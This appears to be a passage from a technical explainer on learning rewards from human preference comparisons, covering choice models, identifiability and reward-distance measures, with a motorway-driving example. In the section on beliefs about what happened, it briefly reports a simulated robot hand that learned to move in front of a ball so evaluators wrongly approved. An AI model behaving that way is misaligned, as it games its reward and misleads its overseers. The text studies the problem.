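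The 94% accuracy is not comparable with the 66% in the passenger survey. Zhou and Ackerman set the language models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so the maximum achievable accuracy was far higher than it would be for people. The held-out pairs also contained only outcomes from the training data, so the test could not show whether the utilities would predict choices involving new outcomes.

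The known-answer check can reveal a broken utility, but it doesn't test how a model weighs pandas against people, because each comparison involves only one kind of life. A driving utility could likewise pass every separate check on gap, comfort and progress and still give them the wrong relative weights.

Utilities that predicted the language models' choices well also did not predict their other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a high-utility outcome beat those written for a low-utility one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard, by contrast, produced the better text 77% of the time.

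## Did the model assume the right account of how people choose?

A fitted utility can predict new answers well and still be wrong about what people want, because its errors can make up for errors in the assumed model of how people choose.

The earlier tests checked whether the Bradley–Terry formula turns differences in utility into the right percentages. With short clips, a developer also has to assume what people are comparing.

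### Partial return and regret

Like Christiano and colleagues, most researchers who learn from clips put the sum of each segment's rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that people compare the sums, which are called partial returns because each covers only part of a trajectory:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

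Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a segment were. Let V(s) be the best return still available from state s. If chance plays no part in what happens,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

A segment has zero regret if every decision in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise.

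Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a car is four steps from its destination, so V(start) is −4. In one clip, the car moves two steps towards the destination. The rewards add up to −2 and the best possible return from there is another −2, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. In another clip, the car moves two steps away. The rewards again add up to −2, but the car is now six steps from its destination, so the regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If people compare partial returns, they should split evenly between the clips, but if they compare regret, 98% should choose the car that moves towards its destination.

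The two accounts can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because the scrape is the only damage shown in either, but regret favours the second.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares V(s) at each step with the average return from the action taken, assuming the best decisions afterwards. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, its trajectory therefore has high regret, even though its partial return may also be high.

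Regret and partial return give identical predictions when two drives start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. V(start) is then the same for both drives, and V(end) is zero. A developer can therefore avoid choosing between the two accounts by asking people to compare whole drives from a shared starting point, though the videos will be longer.

### A wrong account that fits perfectly

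In the example, each step away from the destination adds 2 to the regret and each step towards it adds nothing. Suppose people compare regret, but the developer assumes they compare partial return and learns one reward for steps towards the destination and another for steps away. Any pair of rewards will fit the answers exactly if the reward for a step towards the destination is 2 higher, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the difference in return between two clips of equal length.

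The computer might therefore learn a reward of 1.5 for a step towards the destination and −0.5 for a step away. These rewards predict people's answers to new two-step clips as well as any model could. But a car that drives one step away and one step back earns 1 each time, so going back and forth forever gives the highest return. The true reward was −1 for every step, and people wanted the car to arrive.

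Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare regret and the developer assumes that they do, the choice model is identifiable. This means that, with unlimited answers about every pair of segments, any reward that fits the answers as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The proof uses the fact that the lowest possible regret is zero. A reward that reproduces all the answers must rank the same segments highest, and those segments contain exactly the optimal actions in each state, which determine the optimal policies.

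They also prove that partial return lacks this property in three situations. In one, the example above, trajectories can have different lengths and the answers do not determine a constant added to every reward. In another, each segment is a single step, which contains no information about the discount factor.

The third involves people who answer without error. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. Someone who compares partial returns gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the prize to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. Someone who compares regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, but prefers the safe action when the prize is 9.

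The theorem guarantees the right optimal policies, but not the right ranking of every mediocre drive. It also doesn't show whether people compare regret.

### What people did in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues tested a choice model separately from the utility by teaching people a reward function and then asking for their preferences. Participants learned to control a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. The participants then compared three-step clips on a ten-by-ten map.

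Of 143 people, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on questions about the task and 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers. Because the researchers knew the reward, they only had to fit its scale.

| Account | Log loss | Typical probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even split for every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
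| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

Regret predicts the answers better, but neither account predicts them closely. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two accounts disagree, so regret's advantage would probably be smaller for random clips. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which partial return cannot explain.

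The researchers then tested whether the choice of account affects behaviour. They learned a reward under each account, found the best policy for it and scored that policy with the true reward, on a scale where 0 is as good as acting at random and 1 is optimal. With the first 1,437 answers they collected, the policy from the regret account scored 0.999 and the one from the partial return account scored −12.7.

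That difference came as much from the clips as from the people. In the early pairs, both clips always had the same number of moves before any ending, so under partial return the penalty for a move could not be learned from the answers. The researchers then added pairs in which some clips ended early. With all 1,812 answers, both accounts produced near-optimal policies. With small samples of about 18 to 90 answers, regret produced them more often. But when the researchers applied the learned rewards to 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the accounts at any sample size.

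The study therefore gives good evidence that partial return is an incomplete account of people's answers, and weaker evidence that assuming regret gives better behaviour once there are plenty of well-chosen comparisons. But assuming regret is slow even on a small grid, because the computer has to estimate the best available return under every reward it considers. In simulations, assuming regret when the answers came from partial return also did more harm than the reverse.

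### Beliefs about what happens next

Regret assumes that people know the best available return from every state. A passenger may be mistaken about that. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people compare the bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = sum of rewards + V(end)

Here V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong.

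In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. One clip moves it left, and the other moves it closer to the treasure but incurs twice the penalty. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end may choose the second clip. Someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure, will choose the first. If the grid does not wrap around, an algorithm that assumes regret and correct beliefs will infer that this second person wants the robot at the left edge. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can learn V along with the reward, and so explain the choice by the mistaken belief.

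Clips with different starting points can distinguish this account from the other two. The clips called Towards and Away below both start four steps from the destination. We can add a third clip, Far, which starts ten steps away and moves two steps closer.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Away | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| Far | −2 | 0 | −10 |

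The comparison of Away with Far is the most useful. Partial return predicts an even split. Regret predicts that 98% will choose Far, because the car in Far makes no mistakes. Bootstrapped return predicts that 88% will choose Away, because the car in Away is still closer to its destination.

The delivery data suggest that people's choices fall between regret and bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues fitted a more general formula with separate weights for V(start), the sum of rewards, and V(end). Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and bootstrapped return with correct beliefs corresponds to 0, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, rescaled, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People weighted the van's end point almost as much as both accounts predict, but weighted its starting point only about half as much as regret predicts.

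A researcher could test whether mistaken beliefs affect the answers by showing some passengers a map before they watch the same clips. If their choices change, beliefs about the road ahead were part of the reason.

Marklund and Van Roy argue that bootstrapped return is the safer assumption. With unlimited data, it recovers a suitable reward even if people compare partial returns, since the computer can set V to zero everywhere. It also works if people compare regret, as long as their beliefs are correct. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations. The extra flexibility requires a lot of data. On a five-by-five grid, their method needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the reward to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method recovered the same reward from two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. It learned faster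 when both clips ended in the same state, because V(end) then cancels.

### Beliefs about what happened

People can also misjudge what happens in a clip. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only moved in front of the ball, but evaluators watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A model that attributes their approval to what the hand actually did learns to reward moving in front of the ball without grasping it.

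Their remedy is to separate the features of a trajectory from the features a person believes it has. The true utility is a weighted sum of the real features, and the person's judgement is a sum with the same weights over the believed ones:

true utility = Σ (weight × real feature)

judged utility = Σ (weight × believed feature)

In the motorway example, the tailgating drive has a gap score of 0.2 and a utility of 5.14. Suppose the camera angle makes the gap score look like 0.7. Each point of gap adds 2.8 to the utility, so viewers judge the drive at 5.14 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 6.54, and 71% of them prefer it to the brisk drive at 5.64. Only 38% would prefer it if they saw the gap correctly. A model fitted to these answers with the measured gap will wrongly imply that people care little about tailgating, but it will still predict their answers to videos from the same camera. If printing the measured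 gap on the screen changed the answers, that would reveal the mistake.

The method needs a good description of what people believe when they watch each clip, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify this exactly. They propose using large pretrained AI models to approximate it, but have not tested this. Even a perfect description may not be enough. If viewers always believe the car is keeping to its lane, for example, their answers can't show how much they care about lane-keeping.

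### The other options on the screen

The standard formula extends to more than two options by giving each a share proportional to exp(U). *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong when some options are similar. If a path to the left of an obstacle is as good as a path to the right, the formula gives each 50%. If someone adds two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first, each of the four gets 25%, so the predicted share of people who go left halves even though the left path hasn't changed.

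Their model, LESS, divides each option's share by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

P(x) is proportional to exp(U(x)) / Σ s(x, y)

The similarity s(x, y) is high when x and y have similar features. Three near-identical paths then share the probability that one path would get, and the left path keeps its 50%. In a browser study, people chose first between one path on each side and then from a menu with extra paths on the right. LESS predicted the split between left and right more closely than the standard formula did.

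LESS agrees with Bradley–Terry when there are only two options, because both have the same total similarity, which cancels. The correction for similarity matters when people choose among three or more options, and when utilities are learned from demonstrations, where a person in effect chooses among all possible paths.

An extra option can also make a similar one more attractive. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the menu also offers London without coffee, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. Psychologists have found such effects in many tasks. Under the standard formula, adding an option can never raise another option's share.

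De Peuter and colleagues build on a theory in which people have only a rough sense of each option's utility and of which option is better on each attribute. People combine the two and choose the option that seems best. For example, London with coffee is clearly at least as good as London without it on every attribute, which counts as evidence in its favour. The exact calculation is too slow for fitting utilities, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it and called the result CRCS.

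Asking people to choose between three motorway drives would distinguish these accounts. The options are the cautious drive A, the brisk drive B, and drive E from the dominated pair described earlier, which is slightly worse than B on every feature. Without E, the learned utility predicts that 58% of people will choose B and 42% will choose A. The figures for LESS assume that B and E have a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that A resembles neither.

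| Account | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| LESS | 47% | 37% | 16% |

When E is added, the standard formula keeps the odds of choosing B over A at 1.4 to 1. LESS lowers those odds, since most people who choose E would otherwise have chosen B. CRCS should raise them, because B looks better next to E.

CRCS can also differ from Bradley–Terry when there are only two options, since people still notice which option is ahead on each attribute. De Peuter and colleagues tested this on data in which people picked the more compact of two voting districts. They fitted a utility under each choice model and compared the utility's ordering with separate rankings of six sets of districts by small groups of people. The table includes LCL, an earlier model in which the options shown change the weight of each feature, and LC-CRCS, which combines LCL with CRCS.

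| Choice model | Total log loss on held-out choices | Kendall's tau with people's rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| LCL | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| LC-CRCS | 3,276 | 0.525 |

CRCS has a log loss only 2% lower than Bradley–Terry's, but the utility it learns orders about 81% of pairs as people do, compared with 58% for Bradley–Terry. LCL predicts choices better than CRCS but recovers a much worse ranking, so a developer who chose between those two by how well they predict choices would have picked the worse utility.

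The size of this effect is uncertain. There were only six sets of rankings, and for the ranking test the researchers had to constrain the extra parameters in the more complex models, partly using their own assumptions about plausible values. Some of the improvement may come from those assumptions.

### Changing how people answer

Instead of looking for a choice model that fits people, a developer can try to get people to answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery task. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They had three methods:

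- showing each clip's partial return or regret next to it;
- training people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it, with feedback on practice pairs;
- changing only the question. The usual wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

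They also trained some people on the delivery task and then tested them on a spaceship task with different rewards. The table gives the share of answers that match the intended account, with and without each change.

| Change | Intended account | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities shown | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantities shown | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
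| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, people's answers matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment, which supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues but left less room to move answers further towards regret. Showing people these quantities had large effects, but it requires knowing the reward, which is what a developer is trying to learn. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and it moved answers about ten points towards partial return but did not move them significantly towards regret.

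A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the task with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to both the rewards and the final position. The answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

The experiments with training or new questions had only nine or ten people in each group, and the statistical tests treated each person's many answers as independent. In the training experiment, excluding people for poor understanding or attention may also have left different kinds of people in each group. The researchers excluded nine of the 19 people without special training and nine of the 19 who learned partial return, but only one of the 11 who learned regret.

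### Fitting the people to the model

An obvious objection is that if a developer trains people to follow a formula, reporting that the formula predicts their answers is close to circular, because the training made the data fit the model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their underlying reward without changing the reward itself. They also consider whether the changes just taught people the reward better. They argue that the same group's answers should then have been the easiest to predict under both accounts, but the easiest group to predict differed between them.

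The researchers' best evidence against circularity is the behaviour that the learned rewards produced. They knew the reward they had taught, so they could check the learned rewards against it rather than against the answers. In most of the experiments, rewards learned after a change led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The main exception was training towards partial return, where the answers fitted the account much better but the learned rewards did poorly. The random clips contained too few early endings to determine the penalty for a move, and the results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that determined it.

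This evidence cannot show that the method leaves a passenger's own preferences unchanged, because the participants worked with a reward they had been given. Training seems the most likely to interfere with those preferences. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. People trained on regret averaged 6.3 and people trained on partial return averaged 4.2, so the second group often answered by a rule they did not fully accept. After the training, the researchers asked which path had the highest "score so far", or the highest possible final score, instead of which path people preferred.

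Such answers may be good for learning a reward, but they are a poor standard for testing whether a utility matches what people say they prefer. A developer can fit the utility to answers from trained people or reworded questions, then test it on different, untrained people who are asked only which of two whole drives they prefer. If both drives begin in the same situation and chance plays little part, neither assuming partial return nor assuming regret when fitting the utility will give it an advantage in the test.

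## If several utilities pass, how can one tell them apart?

Passengers ranked the four motorway drives in the order A, B, D, C, but the learned utility put the brisk drive first. A developer could repair the utility in at least two ways. The lower-weight model reduces the weight on progress from 3 to 2.3. The penalty model keeps the weight of 3 but subtracts 10 times the amount by which safety falls below 0.7. The table adds a new drive, F, which is smooth and fast but rather close to the car ahead.

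| Drive | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Lower-weight model | Penalty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.09 | 5.30 |
| B, brisk | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.08 | 5.24 |
| D, parked | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C, tailgating | 0.41 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.44 | 2.24 |
| F, new | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.24 | 4.80 |

Both models rank the original four drives as the passengers do, so Kendall's tau is 1 for each. The survey percentages also give little reason to choose between them. If we multiply each model's utilities by the constant that best fits the 300 answers, the chi-square is 28 for the lower-weight model and 30 for the penalty model. Both exceed the cutoff of 11.1, so neither model fits the percentages well enough.

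The lower-weight model ranks F above A, and the penalty model does the opposite. After the rescaling, the lower-weight model predicts that 58% of people would choose F, and the penalty model predicts 45%. With 200 answers to this one question, sampling error would favour the wrong model only about 3% of the time. One well-chosen question distinguishes the models better than hundreds of others, as in the test that picks the pairs on which two models disagree most.

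If most people choose F, the penalty model is wrong. If most choose A, the lower-weight model is wrong, but the penalty model may be wrong too. A weighted sum with weights of 4 for safety, 0.5 for comfort and 2 for progress also gives the order A, B, D, C and ranks A above F (4.60 to 4.50). To distinguish this sum from the penalty model, one can ask people to compare A with another drive, such as G, with safety 0.7, comfort 1.0 and progress 0.6. The penalty model ranks G above A (5.60 to 5.30), while the weighted sum ranks A above G (4.60 to 4.50).

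*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the same problem. Someone ranks four single features from worst to best. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, as do 1, 3, 4 and 5. With the first set of values, the worst and best features together are better than the middle two (6 against 5), but with the second set they are worse (6 against 7). The paper's method predicts a preference only when all the simplest models that fit the known answers give that preference. Otherwise it makes no prediction, which would be sensible for F and A before anyone has asked about them. Allowing more complicated models can remove a prediction but can't reverse it.

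### Differences that do not matter

Some differences between utilities never need resolving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general criterion for when ambiguity is harmless. If several rewards would produce the same data even with unlimited answers, the ambiguity between them is harmless as long as they all lead to the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity that is harmless for one use can therefore be harmful for another.

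The standard example is potential-based reward shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a bounded number, called its potential, and change the reward for a step from state s to state s′ to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step's addition is discounted once, so it is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, what remains is

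new return = old return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the trajectory goes on forever, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The returns of two trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, as does the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing either one.

Shaping can reverse a comparison between drives that start in different states. Suppose one drive starts on a slip road and has a return of 5, and another starts in the middle lane and has a return of 4. If the slip road has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping changes the returns to 3 and 4, and the predicted share of people who choose the first drive falls from 73% to 27%. The best way to drive from either start stays the same, so a car that can't choose where it starts would behave identically under both rewards.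 But one of the rewards would fail a test that compared drives with different starting points. The difference would matter for a taxi that chooses where to wait for its next passenger.

Short segments also reveal shaping, because γ^T Φ(s_T) has not yet shrunk to zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of whole trajectories from the usual starting states cannot detect any shaping that gives all those states the same potential, and they cannot determine the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach.

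Both results assume that people compare partial returns and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If people compare regret instead, shaping cancels even in short segments. The results also depend on people choosing inconsistently, since only the percentage of choices for each trajectory shows how far apart two trajectories are in utility.

A similar problem arises when a survey never links two groups of drives. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that utilities are comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. If people compare motorway drives only with each other and city drives only with each other, adding 10 to every city drive's utility changes none of the predictions about these comparisons. The difference would show only when a car used the utility to choose between a motorway and a city route. A few comparisons across the two groups would determine the offset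 between their utilities.

### Differences that appear in new conditions

Two utilities can agree wherever people have tested them and still disagree elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes an agent that can reach three places. The user likes the first best, then the second, then the third, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The agent goes to the user's favorite until it becomes unreachable, then goes to the one the user likes least.

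The problem is worse for utilities that researchers infer from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the reward for each action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The model then fits the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wanted, but it describes only their habits, which may not continue when the roads change. The paper cites a proof that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

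Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find the same ambiguity in attitudes to risk in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. They assume the reward is known and learn a curve that turns the total reward into the person's utility. A person's choices in one environment usually fit many such curves, and some of those curves predict the wrong choices once the probabilities or the rewards change. Data from several environments again narrow the set of curves that fit. For passengers, this would mean asking about drives in rain, at night and in heavy traffic, where the same weights have to fit different trade-offs.

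Correlated features cause ambiguity even within one environment. Suppose in all the recorded drives, drivers who keep long gaps also drive slowly. A utility that rewards long gaps and one that rewards low speed then score the drives nearly the same. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) points out that a reward can predict held-out comparisons almost perfectly by relying on a feature that is only correlated with the one people care about. The held-out drives come from the same recordings, so they contain the same correlation.

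Collecting more answers about the same drives is a slow way to tell the utilities apart. If the differences in gap and speed have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is roughly 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.95, a developer needs about ten times as many answers for the same precision, and at 0.99 about 50 times. It takes less work to simulate drives that break the pattern, such as a fast drive with a long gap and a slow one close behind a lorry.

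A missing feature, like the drift over the lane marking in the merge example, is harder to detect, because every candidate may lack it. One test is to show people two drives that match on every measured feature. If most people choose the same drive, all the candidates are missing something, and asking them why they chose it may reveal what it is.

### Attributes that trade meaning

Two hierarchical models can give every drive the same utility and still mean different things by "safety". In the original motorway model, safety combines gap and lane-keeping and has a weight of 4. A rival model could define safety as a mixture of lane-keeping and comfort:

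safety = (1.2 × lane-keeping + 1 × comfort) / 2.2

utility = 2.2 × safety + 2.8 × gap + 3 × progress

Multiplying this out gives the same flat sum as the original, so no comparison of whole drives could tell the two models apart. But the rival gives the tailgating drive a safety score of 0.72 and the brisk drive 0.71, while the original gave them 0.41 and 0.66. If a developer forbade any drive with a safety score below 0.5, the rule would block the tailgating drive under the original model but allow it under the rival.

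Learning several objectives from overall preferences has a similar problem. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that, in the model it studies, comparisons cannot identify the individual objectives. With two objectives, a rich enough set of comparisons determines everything except which is which. With three or more, one can mix the objectives in infinitely many ways, much as a rotation mixes the axes of a graph, and still predict the same answers. The labels on such objectives have to come from another source.

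### When whole-drive choices reveal the structure

The ambiguity shrinks when attributes interact. In *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models*, Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) study hierarchical Choquet models that first put each feature through a curve. They ask when two such models that give every option the same utility must also have the same parts.

If someone has fixed the tree beforehand, the curves and weights are unique under mild conditions, even in a weighted sum. Every feature must make some difference, and each curve must be continuous and span the range from 0 to 1. So once we know that safety consists of gap and lane-keeping, the utilities of whole drives determine its weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This result does not rule out the rival model, which uses a different tree.

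To recover the tree as well, the proof mainly needs two further conditions:

- No node may be additive, even in part. For example, a node that adds min(gap, lane-keeping) to min(comfort, progress) could equally be three nodes, one for each minimum and one for their sum.
- No node may be a bare minimum, because the node above could absorb it. The smaller of progress and min(gap, lane-keeping) is just the smallest of the three.

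Under these conditions, bends in the utility reveal the tree. The earlier Choquet version of the motorway model shows how:

utility = 2 × safety + comfort + progress + 4 × min(safety, progress)

A drive with a gap of 0.6 and lane-keeping of 0.8 has a safety of 0.66. As its progress increases, each extra 0.1 adds 0.5 to the utility until progress reaches 0.66, and only 0.1 after that. The point where the gain drops moves up by 0.03 if lane-keeping rises by 0.1, and by 0.07 if the gap does. Dividing these shifts by 0.1 gives the safety weights, 0.3 for lane-keeping and 0.7 for the gap, so the weights can be found without asking anyone about safety.

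This model does not satisfy the first condition because it simply adds comfort. A tree in which safety and progress form their own node, with comfort added at the top node, could produce the same utilities. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because the bend still shows what belongs to safety.

Finding a bend in real survey data would take hundreds of answers at several points, because the share of people choosing the drive with 0.1 more progress would fall only from 62% below the bend to 52% above it. The proof assumes we know the utility of every possible option. Bresson and colleagues leave open how much data it takes to learn the tree, and whether two models with nearly equal utilities must have nearly equal weights.

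Additive models have no such bends, but researchers can measure their curves with matching questions, as Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026) do in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*. The researcher describes two options that differ on two features and leaves one value blank, and the person fills in the value that would make the options equally good. In the paper's example, one electric car costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km, and the person says what price would make a car with a range of 400 km equally attractive.

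A matching question could clearly distinguish the two repaired models. It could describe a drive with a gap of 0.2, lane-keeping of 0.8 and progress of 1.0, then ask how much progress would make a similar drive with a gap of 0.5 equally good. The lower-weight model implies an answer of 0.63, while the penalty model implies 0.02 because the longer gap removes most of the penalty. A real survey would have to use metres and minutes, and many people would find it harder to name a number than to choose between videos.

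Auriau and colleagues also prove that a finite series of matching questions can identify the models of two people even when nobody knows which of them gave which answer. The proof assumes that people answer without errors and that the curves are made of straight pieces with known joints. Passengers will make errors, but the result shows that individual preferences can sometimes be recovered from mixed answers.

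### Asking about one attribute at a time

The most direct way to test the middle level of a hierarchical model is to ask people about it. A researcher can ask them which of two drives is safer, rather than which they prefer, and compare the answers with the model's safety scores. If most people call the brisk drive safer than the tailgating one, the rival model's safety scores are wrong, even though it assigns the same utilities as the original.

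Whether two formulas can be told apart also depends on which drives are compared. Reversing the weights of gap and lane-keeping left the four original drives in the same order for safety. But the order changes for a drive with a gap of 0.8 and lane-keeping of 0.4 and another with a gap of 0.5 and lane-keeping of 0.9. Their safety scores are 0.68 and 0.62 with the correct weights, and 0.52 and 0.78 with the reversed weights, so a single question about which drive is safer separates the two formulas.

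The researcher should ideally put these questions to people who have not recently said which drive they prefer. Someone who has chosen the brisk drive may justify the choice by calling that drive safer, which would make the attribute seem to predict preferences better than it does. The researcher should also keep some attribute questions out of the fitting, as with comparisons of whole drives.

Asking about both attributes and preferences helps to locate a fault. If the safety scores match people's answers about safety but the utility mispredicts which drives they prefer, the weights, the way of combining attributes or another attribute is probably wrong. If the utility predicts preferences well but the safety scores fail, the model may still be fine for ranking whole drives, but that doesn't justify using its safety score alone or adjusting its weight on safety. The lower-weight and penalty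 models use the same safety score, so only a question about the trade-off can separate them.

People may also mean different things by "safety". Low agreement would then limit how well any safety score could match their judgments, just as it does for preferences.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

When a researcher already has a reference reward, a computer can compare a learned reward with it directly. The difficulty is to ignore harmless differences such as shaping and scale. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, does this in three steps:

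1. For each state s, calculate m(s), the average reward for a step from s to a randomly chosen next state. Let M be the average of m(s) over all states.
2. Standardise the reward of each step by adding γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM. This removes any shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

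Suppose a car is always in either the slow lane or the fast lane, and γ is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends in the fast lane. The shaped version gives the fast lane a potential of 4. A different reward, "weaving", is 1 for each lane change.

| Step | True | Shaped | True and shaped, standardised | Weaving | Weaving, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to slow | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
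| Slow to fast | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast to slow | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast to fast | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Before standardisation, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of only 0.6. Afterwards they are identical, so the distance between them is 0. The weaving reward has a correlation of 0 with the true reward and a distance of 0.71 from it.

The result depends on which steps the correlation includes. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with a reward called Mirage, which they designed to score well on such measures despite being wrong. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from simulated preferences. Agents trained on the true reward averaged a return of −5.2.

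| Reward | Distance, random agent's steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture of both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks almost perfect when the distance is measured only on the expert's steps, because the expert never goes near the remote spot. Measuring it on the mixture reveals the flaw. A developer who measured the distance only on good driving could likewise mistake a flawed utility for a good one.

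EPIC also averages over steps that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network is not trained on such steps, so the reward it assigns them is arbitrary. The paper's distance, DARD, instead uses a model of the environment to choose likely next states. In two simulations, it predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

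Both measures can be unreliable when the data cover few of the steps they average over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but an agent that can only move to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose a distance with extra averages that make it less affected by such gaps.

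In *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) offer stronger guarantees. They remove shaping and any change that leaves each action's average reward the same, then divide each reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. It also gives upper and lower limits on the largest share of the achievable return that someone could lose by relying on the wrong reward. The researchers prove that EPIC gives no such upper limit.

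In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from using the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates of STARC distances can be poor in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order.

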